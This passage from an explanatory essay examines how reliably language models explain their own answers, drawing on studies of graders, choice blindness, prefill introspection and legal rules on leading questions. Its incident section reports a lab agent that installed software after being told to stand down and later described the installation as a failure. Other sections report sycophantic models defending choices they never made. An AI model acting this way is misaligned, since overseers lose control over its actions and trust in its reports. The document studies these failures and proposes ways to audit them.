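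The results don't establish Lee's further suggestion that such explanations should be read as plausible text rather than as reports of what produced the answer. DeepSeek may have been right that it relied on stereotypes, since it attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions. A model can correctly identify an error and still repeat it, especially in a new session. Lee could have tested DeepSeek's explanation by rewriting the 17-year-old's answer in a casual style and checking whether DeepSeek then attributed it correctly.

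Revealing the labels was also a kind of leading prompt, because models that had chosen wrongly learned that they had an error to explain. Every model saw the labels, so we don't know how DeepSeek would have explained its choices without them. Asking for reasons before the reveal, in a separate neutral branch, would show how much of the self-criticism came from the prompt. The study also used only three short texts, chosen because they run against expectations.

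### Graders that plausible explanations mislead

Coding thousands of explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often use another model as the grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how easily a plausible explanation misleads such graders. They gave 14 models 180 questions about images, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They kept each proposed answer the same while changing the explanation that came with it.

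| | No explanation | Plain justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The rate at which graders rejected wrong answers fell by 12.7 points when they saw a plain justification and by 13.8 points when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written to be persuasive lowered the rate no more than plain ones did. But the graders' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because they also accepted more right answers.

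Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a grader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general willingness to accept answers. If *W* is the share of wrong answers it rejects and *R* is the share of right answers it rejects, then:

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

strictness = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the averages in the table, a plain justification barely changes discrimination, from 0.54 to 0.61, and lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the graders more lenient but hardly any better at spotting errors.

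The content of the explanation affected how strictly graders judged answers. Empty text formatted as an explanation made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Knowing the subject only partly protected graders from being persuaded. On a separate set of easy questions, 93% of which the graders could answer correctly themselves, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

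These graders judged answers, not reasons. A grader deciding whether "I went by the climate" is the true reason a model answered "Rome" has even less to check against than a grader with an image. The safest course is to ask the grader only which reasons an explanation gives, and to use counterfactual tests to check whether those reasons are true.

The tester can also include some empty explanations and some taken from other answers. A grader that finds the suggested reason in these is responding to something other than the text. If the grader must judge correctness, the tester should report its results separately for right and wrong answers, since overall accuracy would hide the leniency.

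Changing the instructions helps some graders. Cai and colleagues found that telling graders to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. But the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate by 23 points and lowered another's by 1, so testers have to try it on the grader they are using.

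People should also grade a sample of the explanations themselves, without seeing the automated grader's marks. Islam and colleagues did this with 200 responses, and their automated graders agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on where in the reasoning a model had first given in. Lee reports that the AI tools she used for coding and analysis altered an answer key and invented a quotation as evidence, and that she caught both errors by checking by hand. A tester can have the grader quote the words that express each reason, then use a text search to confirm that they appear in the explanation.

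## Prompts that misstate what the model said

Suppose a model says that Rome is further north than New York, and the user then asks, "Why did you say New York was further north?" If the model defends New York, anyone can see the error by reading the transcript, without running further tests. By contrast, if the model says it based its answer on climate, a grader can't look up whether that is true.

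### Choice blindness in people

People make a similar error, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

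People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including those who later claimed to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones.

Independent raters judged the explanations of swapped choices to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones. Some participants gave reasons that fit only the face they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fit only their original choice. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her because she smiled.

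The effect extends beyond faces to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) reports that people tasting jam and smelling tea noticed no more than a third of swaps. They missed at least half the swaps even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People may have noticed and been too polite to object. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but a newer experiment suggests that counting only objections can underestimate how often people notice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online workers chose the better of two AI-written responses, then sometimes saw the other one under a heading that said they had selected it. They objected to 18 of 200 swaps (9%). In another 69 cases, their written reasons matched the response they had originally picked. The reasons matched the substitute in 42 cases and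 were too vague to classify in the remaining 71. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

It's also fairly sensible to trust a photograph someone has just handed you. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

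Wu ran a version of the experiment on 15 language models from eight companies. Each model read 200 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, chose the better response in each pair and explained its choice. Wu then continued the conversation in three ways, with the model's choice and explanation still in the transcript:

| Condition | Choice the user attributes to the model | What the user adds |
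|---|---|---|
| Calm misattribution | The response it rejected | A request to say more about why that response is stronger |
| Open pressure | The response it chose | "I think Response [the other one] is much better," and advice to reconsider |
| Control | The response it chose | The same request as in the first condition |

The misleading prompt misstated the model's choice in a friendly tone, with the words "Great, so you preferred Response A." The control prompt was identical except that it named the correct response, so any difference in the model's explanations came from the false attribution, not the request to elaborate.

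Most of the 15 models corrected the user when the user misstated what they had said. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When the user openly pressed for a preferred response, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time.

The median covers only 13 models because of a coding error. In the first run, with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the pressure prompt also misattributed the choice. Wu corrected this for the other 13 models and excluded the first two from the pressure results. The calm misattribution and control prompts were the same for all 15.

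In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 misattributions. In the one it missed, it had chosen Response B and called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. When the user said it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear, and criticised B for going off on a tangent. But its reply began "Choice: A", so it may have been making a new choice and justifying that. The user had also asked what makes A stronger, which a model can answer without claiming to have chosen A earlier. Asking "Why did you choose A?" would have tested more directly whether the model misdescribed its earlier choice.

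### Removing the earlier reasoning

Wu also ran a version in which the model's first reply contained only the letter of its choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. The largest rise Wu singles out was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every misattribution with or without their earlier reasons. Most models showed nothing like DeepSeek-R1's rise, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that it was general by describing a surge "from near-zero to over 50%".

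Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring, which seems too harsh. If a user makes a false claim about what a model wrote, comparing the claim with the text is the right way to catch it, just as a careful person would check their sent emails before answering "Why did you agree to this?" The result does show that some models check unreliably. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution about half the time, even though the single letter was still in the transcript and contradicted the user.

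A long explanation may help a model resist a user's misstatement of its earlier answer simply because the explanation contradicts the misstatement many times. Someone who wants that resistance therefore has reason to ask for an explanation along with the original answer, whether or not it reflects how the model reached that answer.

Wu also reports that models accepted the misattribution more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu classed a preference as weak if the human annotators had preferred the other response, which doesn't measure how strongly the model preferred its own choice. In those cases, the user was attributing to the model the response that people had preferred, which may have been easier to defend because it was better. Asking the model to choose many times, with the two responses in different orders, would show how firm its preference was.

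### Failing to check or wanting to agree

A model could accept a false attribution because it didn't check the transcript, or because it checked and went along with the user anyway. The replies would look the same, but comparing misattribution prompts with pressure prompts helps to distinguish the two causes, because pressure prompts state the model's choice correctly and so contain no error for the model to catch.

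Most of the models rejected the calm misattribution but gave in to pressure. They could evidently find their earlier choices, so failing to check doesn't explain why they gave in. If a model accepted the misattribution but held firm under pressure, failing to check would be the better explanation, since the model showed little tendency to go along with the user.

The comparison also suggests that the tendency to agree has limits. These models readily changed a judgement to suit the user, but most did not accept a false statement about a letter they had just written. Someone who asks a model to explain an earlier answer can therefore be moderately confident that it will correct a misstatement of the answer, but less confident that it will reject a false reason for it. Suggesting a reason is more like the pressure prompt, because the transcript may contain nothing that refutes the reason.

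Some of the switches behind the 91.4% figure may have been reasonable, unlike the model's defenses of choices it never made. Judging which of two responses is better is often a matter of taste, and researchers agreed with the dataset's annotators only about 63% of the time. A user's opinion is some evidence, and the prompt explicitly advised the model to reconsider.

The design also leaves out a useful condition, in which the attribution is wrong and the user applies pressure. Wu deliberately tested only the other three combinations of right or wrong attribution, with or without pressure. The first two models received the missing condition by mistake, and running it on all 15 would show whether pressure makes models accept false statements that they would otherwise correct.

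### Words placed in a model's reply

In Wu's experiment, the user misstated what the model had said, but the transcript was accurate. A developer can also make the transcript itself wrong by writing part of the model's reply for it, which is called prefilling. The model's input then includes words it didn't generate, presented as its own.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to study whether Anthropic's models can consult their own earlier states. The experiment went like this:

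1. The user shows the model an ordinary sentence and asks what word comes to mind.
2. Lindsey inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident. But they could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey altered the activations to find out whether the models were also using internal information.

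Like Cox and colleagues, he used steering. He took the model's activations when a user asked it about bread and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. Without changing the text, he added the result to the activations for the original sentence, which came before the inserted reply. The model then tended to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case, it started to explain, acknowledged that its explanation was bizarre and backed down.

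Lindsey tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. He compared how often a model disowned the word after he added the matching pattern with how often it did so after he added nothing or the pattern for an unrelated word, using the lower of those two rates. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, it was largest when he altered a layer just past the middle of the model. Adding the pattern to the user's later question instead had no similar effect. The paper's often-repeated success rate of about 20% comes from a different experiment, in which Opus models had to detect an added pattern and name the concept. Lindsey stresses that all these abilities are highly unreliable.

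The text was the same with and without the pattern, so rereading the words alone can't explain the different replies. The model must have used something it computed while processing the sentence, perhaps its prediction of what it would say next. It may still have no separate memory, because processing the same text again would have given the same results except where Lindsey had changed them.

It's less clear that the model was consulting an *intention*. The added pattern may have made the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a natural reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, but it could have done so while associating the sentence with bread.

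*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers related evidence without using an artificial pattern. The researchers asked a model to answer a question and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They then replaced the stored results for the user's question with those from a more specific question, such as one about haggis. When the model had freely written about a different topic, this led it to report a prefill that hadn't happened. When the answer had been prefilled, using stored results that matched the inserted topic made the model less likely to notice.

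Both experiments suggest that models compare the words in a reply with what they expected to write. This could help a model notice that a word isn't its own, even if it can't identify what it would have said instead. In a replication of Lindsey's experiments on added concepts, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was odd even when they couldn't identify the concept, and often guessed common words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether such detection involves any representation of the model's own state, or whether the model only reacts to an irregularity and then reports it.

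A test of whether models recognise their own words should include unaltered replies, because otherwise a model that disowned every reply would get a perfect score. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on altered and unaltered conversations, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%. In *Prefill awareness*, a summary of this work, Africa, Souly and colleagues describe the ability as inconsistent and shallow, and say that models rarely mention tampering unless asked.

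Under some conditions, a model's report about its own reply can depend on what it computed before the reply. But when Lindsey changed that computation, the model gave reasons for choosing a word it had never chosen, much as Johansson's participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

### When accepting a correction is reasonable

It isn't always a mistake for a model to believe a user about what it said. In a new session, the model may have nothing else to go on. Suppose it answers "Rome" in 85% of fresh conversations and "New York" in 15%, and that users report its earlier answers correctly 95% of the time. A user says that it answered "New York" yesterday. The odds that it did are:

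(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 3.4

That is a probability of about 77%, so the model should treat the user's report as probably correct. But the report is evidence only that the model gave the answer, not of why it did, so the model should say that it can't see the conversation and offer any reasons as guesses.

The record of an earlier answer can also be available but ambiguous. If the model wrote, "New York seems further north because of its winters, but Rome is," a hurried reader might take the first half as its answer. A model might also give one answer and correct itself later in the same reply. A user who then says "You told me New York" is partly right, and the model should explain both statements rather than just accept or reject the user's claim.

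Neither excuse applies to the models in Wu's main experiment. The transcript included the original choice, labelled with a letter and usually accompanied by a paragraph defending it. The user might still have made an innocent mistake, perhaps because they saw the two responses in a different order. In that case, the helpful reply is to say which response the model chose and ask if the user meant the other one. If the model simply defends the wrong response, the user stays confused.

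If a model accepts a misstatement of its earlier answer, this may also affect later turns, since Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is less likely to change an answer that appears to be its own.

### Quoting and locating the answer first

A user can avoid most misstatements by settling what the model said before asking why:

1. Copy the earlier answer exactly from the transcript, including any stated confidence. For example: "Earlier you wrote, 'Rome is further north. I am 85% confident.'"
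2. Ask the model to find those words and copy the sentence that comes before or after them. Tell it to say so if it can't find them.
3. Compare its reply with the saved transcript. A text search is enough.
4. Only then ask, in a separate message, "Why did you give that answer, and how sure were you when you gave it?"

Paraphrasing in the first step can reintroduce the error. For example, "You thought it was probably Rome" makes 85% sound less certain. The second step asks for a neighbouring sentence because a model could repeat the user's quotation without finding it in the conversation. If the answer was a single word, the model can copy the question it was answering instead. The last step is separate because a model that receives all the steps at once may start explaining a false quotation before checking it.

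Neither Wu nor Lindsey tested this procedure, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. A tester could take a set of frozen answers and continue from each in three ways: with a false attribution followed immediately by "why?", with the same false attribution but the locating step before "why?", and with a correct quotation. If the locating step makes models reject false attributions, the original failures probably came from not checking. If a model correctly copies out "Rome is further north" and then explains why it said New York, it is accepting the user's claim despite having the correct answer in its context. The correct quotations test whether a model has just become more likely to deny what it wrote, even when the user quotes it accurately.

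The check can establish less in a new session. If the user pastes in the old transcript, the model can find the quotation but cannot confirm that the transcript is complete or that it wrote the words. To confirm either, the user needs the provider's logs or a copy saved at the time.

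## What rules for questioning witnesses offer for questioning models

Logs matter even more when the model is an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files without a person carrying out each step. When an agent does damage, investigators can question it much as they would question a witness.

### One incident and three accounts

In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) describe an incident at a University of Cincinnati epidemiology lab that used six agents. The main agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had unrestricted access to a computer's command line. Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

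Cuadros, who built the system, had shared information about a new command-line tool for Google's office software. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined its security or shown that the lab needed it, and Cuadros agreed to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to "stand down", and the main agent acknowledged the message.

Six hours later, Cuadros forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked the main agent whether it had any insights from the day. It replied that the lab's setup was "brittle" and that the tool was the solution. Cuadros answered "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote in Spanish, "With your approval, I will proceed to install," and ran the first of six commands in the same turn:

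1. It tried to install a set of add-ons called skills, but gave up when the installer asked for confirmation.
2. It repeated the command with an option that skips the confirmation. This installed 107 skills and overwrote the list of the lab's own 17.
3. It tried to set up a login for the tool, but the computer couldn't find the program.
4. It installed the program for the whole computer.
5. It tried the login again and learned that it needed a second Google program.
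6. It tried to install the second program with administrator rights, which it didn't have.

Cuadros noticed about twelve minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop. The agent then explained itself three times.

The first time, Cuadros had just written, "Why are you trying to install it, I did not approve it." The agent admitted the error and said it had misread "continué" as approval.

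The agent gave its second account 18 hours after the thread, in an unprompted message to the reviewing agent. It wrote that it had tried to install the skills but "the process failed" because a program was missing and it lacked administrator rights. It suggested that the lab needed a better way to manage such installations, but didn't mention that this one was unauthorised.

The third came when Cuadros debriefed the agent about the incident. The agent now said that the article had persuaded it, and that it had let a general instruction to be proactive outweigh a specific order to stand down. It said it had already decided to install the tool and had "latched onto" his reply as permission.

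### Checking the accounts against the logs

The lab had kept the conversation, the commands and the messages between agents, so some of these claims can be checked:

| What the agent said | When | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| It took "continué" as approval | After 12 minutes | It had written "with your approval" at the time |
| Installing the skills failed | After 18 hours | The computer had installed all 107 |
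| A program was missing and it lacked administrator rights | After 18 hours | Correct |
| The reviewing agent had told it to stand down | Debrief | Correct, and it had acknowledged the order |
| It judged the setup "brittle" just before the article arrived | Debrief | The published logs first show this judgement after the article arrived |
| Google's name made the article seem authoritative | Debrief | No record could confirm this |

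The second account is the least accurate. The last command failed, but the agent described the whole installation as a failure when most of the damage came from the parts that had worked. Anyone who relied on its message would have had no reason to look for 107 new folders. The reviewing agent found and removed the program the main agent had installed for the whole computer, but it missed the folders and the overwritten list. A fuller review uncovered them three days after the incident.

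The debrief is better on the facts, but much of it concerns motives that no log records. It is also inconsistent about timing. The agent correctly said that the order to stand down came "earlier that day", but then reconstructed its reasoning as dismissing a decision based on what was known "yesterday". It introduced that reconstruction with "My flawed logic was likely", which suggests it was guessing.

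Cuadros and Maiga contrast the debrief with the unprompted message, and recommend that investigators ask structured questions instead of relying on what an agent volunteers. The broken order did come up in the debrief but not in the message. But the two accounts also differed in audience, purpose, and timing. After the 18-hour review, the lab sent the agent a formal correction and added a "zero tolerance" policy on installing software. If the debrief came after that, the lab had already told the agent that it had broken a rule.

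The wording of the debrief questions could also have shaped the answers, but the paper prints only the answers. One group of answers appears under the heading "On the Persuasive Effect of the Trigger Content". If Cuadros asked about the article in those terms, his question presupposed that it had been persuasive. Cuadros and Maiga theorize that the agent made a "directive weighting error", and in the debrief the agent blames "a critical weighting error". Without the questions, we can't tell who introduced the idea, so the agent's agreement adds little support to the theory. They do, however, treat the debrief as a generated narrative and rest their main claims on the logs.

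They also caution that one incident can show that an agent escalated in this way despite an order not to, but not how often agents do so or whether the article caused it. The agent had wanted the tool before it saw the thread, and it had instructions both to "ask first" when uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". It also gave each of its accounts only once, so nobody knows how much they would have varied if Cuadros had asked the same question ten times. The case does show that an agent can leave the most important facts out of its report, and that checking the logs can reveal the omission.

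### Leading questions in court

Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs leading questions in US federal courts. Under its current wording, as reproduced by the State Bar of Michigan, lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness they called, except where necessary to develop the testimony. Courts should ordinarily allow them on cross-examination, when the other side's lawyer questions the witness.

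Both halves of the rule depend on how easily the witness will accept a suggestion. A witness usually favours the side that called them, and may simply agree with whatever that side's lawyer proposes. The jury would then hear the lawyer's account instead of the witness's own. The legal text *§ 20.03 LEADING QUESTIONS* explains that the law assumes the witness is less susceptible on cross-examination. A witness who distrusts the questioner has a reason to resist suggestions.

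The exceptions follow the same logic. A lawyer who calls a hostile witness may ask leading questions even on direct examination. But if a patient sues a doctor and calls the doctor as a witness, the doctor's own lawyer shouldn't ask leading questions on cross-examination, because the doctor will readily agree. The New York State Bar Association quotes the official note to the rule, which calls this cross-examination "in form only and not in fact".

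A sycophantic model treats almost every questioner the way the doctor treats his own lawyer. The reason for banning leading questions on direct examination therefore fully applies to it, but the reason for allowing them on cross-examination mostly doesn't. An investigator's hostility doesn't make the model wary of agreeing, and may make it more likely to agree. Cuadros's accusing question, for example, got an immediate admission of error.

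Still, a leading question can bring out a fact the witness omitted. Asking "The reviewing agent told you to stand down, didn't it?" would have drawn attention to the order missing from the 18-hour message. An investigator can safely ask this because the logs contain the order. Asking "You were carried away by the article, weren't you?" is riskier because nothing in the logs could show that a "yes" was wrong.

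### The order of an interview

Investigators take a witness's account before courtroom rules apply, often months before. Many police forces teach interviewers to begin that first conversation by asking for a free account, with a prompt such as "Tell me everything that happened", and not to interrupt. The interviewer then asks open questions about things the witness has mentioned, such as "You said a man came in. Describe him." Specific questions, such as "What colour was his coat?", come last and fill the gaps. Interviewers avoid leading questions, such as "His coat was red, wasn't it?", or keep them as a last resort.

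Asking for a free account before specific questions limits how much the witness can learn from the interviewer. Even with a fair specific question, a witness asked about the colour of a coat learns that there was a coat. A free account given first can't contain information from later questions, but it is usually incomplete, so those questions are still necessary.

For the Cincinnati agent, the sequence might begin with "Describe what you did after I sent you the thread, and why." If the agent mentioned the installation, the next question could be "What led up to the first command?" A more specific question could follow, such as "What did you take 'continué' to mean?" None of these questions indicates whether the agent broke a rule. The agent's 18-hour message was close to a free account, and the failings of that message are a reason to use the later stages as well, rather than to skip the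 first.

### Questioning copies of a transcript

An interviewer who asks a human witness questions in the wrong order may do permanent harm. Loftus and Palmer's viewers, for example, could never return to the state they were in before they heard "smashed". But an interviewer can copy a model's transcript before anyone asks about the incident, so a leading question in one copy doesn't affect the others.

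Investigators can question a model in separate branches of the same conversation, so they have much less reason to avoid leading questions altogether. They can take the neutral account in one branch, as on direct examination, and test it with leading questions in others, as on cross-examination. The neutral account needs its own branch because an answer given after a suggestion depends on that suggestion, even if the next question is neutral.

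Suppose Cuadros had saved the transcript when he typed "Stop" and continued from it in three separate branches. In the first, he asks the neutral question about "continué". In the second, he says, "You thought I had approved it, didn't you?" In the third, he says, "You had decided to install it whatever I said, didn't you?" The real agent gave something like the second branch's suggested explanation after twelve minutes, and something like the third's in the debrief. If the agent agrees with both suggestions, its agreement isn't evidence for either explanation. The account is stable if the agent instead repeats its answer to the neutral question in both of the other branches.

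Investigators can use the test mainly to judge how much weight to put on the model's agreement. Whether an account stays stable doesn't settle whether it is true. The model may produce the same plausible but false story every time because the transcript makes that story easy to generate, and a model that changes its account to match a suggestion may have been right before the change.

Investigators can also suggest something the logs contradict, such as "You asked the reviewing agent before installing it, didn't you?" A model that accepts this will probably accept false reasons too. A rejection is only mildly reassuring, though, because most models in Wu's experiment corrected misstatements but still gave in to open pressure.

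Branching works only if each copy starts from the same state, which is harder to ensure with agents than with chatbots. Many agents keep notes in files and load them into later conversations. If two branches share those files, a suggestion made in one can reach the other. The Cincinnati agents exchanged messages through shared files, and the lab changed the main agent's instructions after the incident. To restore the agent that installed the tool, investigators would therefore have needed its instructions and files as they were that evening, as well as a copy of the conversation.

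The provider may also have replaced the model with a newer version. Investigators should then label its account as an outsider's.

Copying a conversation can't restore hidden reasoning that the service has discarded. The branches may all agree because the model reconstructs that reasoning from the same surrounding text in each one.

Even with branching, an investigator may read a suggestion into the neutral account, so a colleague who hasn't seen the other branches should read that account first.

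### Proposed Federal Rule 707

US courts have been considering a rule for AI-generated evidence, which one might have expected to address prompts. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee responsible for the rule, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that it would close a gap. When a human expert relies on AI, the expert's testimony must meet the reliability standards of Rule 702, but those standards may not apply if a party offers the AI's output without an expert.

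The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it at a meeting in May 2026. The revised draft would require the party offering the output to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. That party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain the system. The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment and planned to consult specialists first.

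The committee held that discussion in Boston on October 15, 2026. Panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In early November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules project. The committee next meets on April 14, 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*. Rule 707 is therefore still a draft, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

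Neither the draft nor its explanatory note mentions the wording of prompts. Under the note, judges should consider whether the "inputs" are sufficient, but its example is training data that doesn't represent the relevant population. The note also describes a technician who "enters a question and prints out the answer", but the concern there is that the technician can't vouch for the system, not that the question might be slanted. A judge could decide that a leading prompt made the application of a method unreliable, but nothing in the draft suggests doing so.

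The rule might not cover an agent's self-explanation, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An explanation such as "I took his reply as approval" is closer to what an ordinary witness says about their own conduct.

The note is still useful for its questions about what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, because branching depends on the same conditions. Furman writes that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined", but the note also suggests that opponents could challenge AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies, and branching is a way to find them.

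According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), an Ontario committee has proposed civil rules that would go further, requiring parties to disclose the prompts behind AI-generated evidence, the system used and how it was trained. Parties could still ask leading questions, but the other side could see those questions and try different ones.

### Questioning an agent after an incident

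Many causes of an incident are beyond what the agent could report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three kinds: system factors such as training and standing instructions, contextual factors such as the task and tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suspect that a combination of training changes was responsible, and asking GPT-4o would not have helped. In Cincinnati, the conflicting instructions and the unrestricted command line were on record, and only the misreading of "continué" called for the agent's own account.

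The following procedure therefore calls for learning as much as possible from the records before questioning the model. It adapts the interview sequence to saved transcripts, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Stop the agent and save its state.** Keep the conversation, command logs, any reasoning the service provides, the agent's instructions and memory files, the model version and the settings. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers retain activity logs and system documentation for investigators. Do this before asking the agent anything.
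2. **Work out what happened from the records.** Compare the files on the computer with an earlier backup instead of relying on messages about them. In Cincinnati, this would have exposed the 107 folders at once.
3. **List what the records leave open.** One question might be whether the agent treated the order to stand down as still in force. Whether the installation succeeded doesn't belong on the list, because the logs already show that it did.
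4. **Prepare the copies.** Start each from the moment before anyone asked about the incident, with its own copy of the memory files. Disconnect the tools or replace them with simulated ones, so that an agent that still sees a missing program as a problem can't try to install it again.
5. **Ask for a free account.** Use the same neutral request in several copies, and note which claims appear every time.
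6. **Continue with open questions, then specific ones.** Begin with what the agent mentioned. Before asking about a particular message, have the agent find and quote it.
7. **Put leading questions in separate copies.** Suggest opposing explanations, and include at least one statement that the logs contradict.
8. **Compare every claim with the records.** Mark it as confirmed, contradicted or unrecorded. A claim about motives will nearly always be unrecorded, and a convincing tone shouldn't promote it.
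9. **Test the reasons that matter.** Go back to the point before the incident and rerun it many times with simulated tools, changing one thing at a time. If the agent blames the article, leave out the article. If it blames "continué", replace the word with "Tell me more about the first point." An explanation gains support if removing the supposed cause makes the agent install the tool less often.
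10. **Publish the questions with the answers.** Include the exact wording, the order and the number of runs, so that a reader can see which parts of the explanation came from the agent and which the investigator had suggested.

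## Writing and testing a rule that screens prompts

Most people who ask a model to explain itself won't word their questions as carefully as an investigator who follows this procedure, so an organisation might want software to check the wording for them. A prompt screen is a rule or program that accepts, rejects, rewrites or labels a request for self-explanation according to its wording.

### Four rules for one question

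In the Rome example, the user asked, "You were mostly guessing from the climate, weren't you?" Four possible rules would deal with that question in different ways:

| Rule | What happens to the climate question | Who would apply it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only fixed templates | The user can't type it, and presses a button that sends "Why did you answer Rome, and how sure were you when you answered?" | The company that builds the product | Users can't follow up or object |
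| Reject leading prompts | A classifier flags it, and the user has to reword it | The product company or the model's provider | Training the classifier, and blocking some fair questions |
| Rewrite leading prompts | A second model changes it to "What did you base your answer on?" | The product company or the model's provider | An extra model call, and a risk of changing what the user meant |
| Report a neutral branch | The model answers it, and the user also sees the reply to a neutral question in a separate copy | Anyone who holds the transcript, including an auditor | At least twice as many replies to generate, and two accounts to interpret |

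A rule that allows only template prompts is the easiest to enforce, because nobody has to judge a user's wording. But it stops users from asking specific questions, such as whether the model considered New York's cold winters.

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. To train one, people have to label many prompts as leading or neutral, and they will disagree about cases such as "Were you guessing?" A user whose prompt is rejected also gets no explanation of the model's answer and has to try again, and may find a wording that makes the same suggestion but that the classifier accepts.

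A rewrite should remove the suggested reason as well as the pressure to agree. Removing "weren't you?" leaves "Were you mostly guessing from the climate?", which is less insistent but still offers the climate as a reason. "What did you base your answer on?" removes the suggestion, but it no longer asks whether the model relied on the climate, which is what the user wanted to know. The service should show the user the new wording and save both versions. Otherwise the record will pair the explanation with a question the model never received.

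A neutral branch lets the user see that the two accounts differ by putting the latitudes and 85% next to the climate and 60%, but it doesn't prevent the distorted reply. Each branch needs several runs, as in any such comparison.

### Turning statements into questions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has studied whether rewriting a prompt makes models less sycophantic. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 40 yes/no questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. GPT-5 also rewrote each question as ten statements, half asserting the claim and half denying it. Some gave the view flatly, some began "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user".

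GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times. Two models then graded the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15, adding up scores for five habits, such as flattery and excessive agreement.

Responses to questions scored close to zero, and responses to the other prompts scored 24 percentage points higher. That gap is hard to interpret, because 24% of the 15-point scale is 3.6 points and the median score across all conditions was 1. Part of it may come from the scoring, since a plain question states no view for the model to agree with. The gap is also between prompts that were questions from the start and prompts that weren't, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewriting a prompt as a question, although MLex's *Phrasing of prompts can shift chatbots' agreement levels, UK testing finds* (2026) suggests it does.

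The researchers tested rewriting separately, in two versions. In the one-step version, the model restated the user's claim as a question and answered it in the same reply. In the two-step version, one model wrote the question and another model answered it. For comparison, they told a model to respond "without being sycophantic".

They estimated how each treatment changed the log odds that a response would score above any given level. A lower estimate means less sycophancy. The difference between two estimates gives a ratio of odds, so two-step rewriting cut the odds by a factor of e^(1.13 + 0.55), or about 5.4:

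| Treatment | Estimate | Odds of a higher score divided by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 5.4 |

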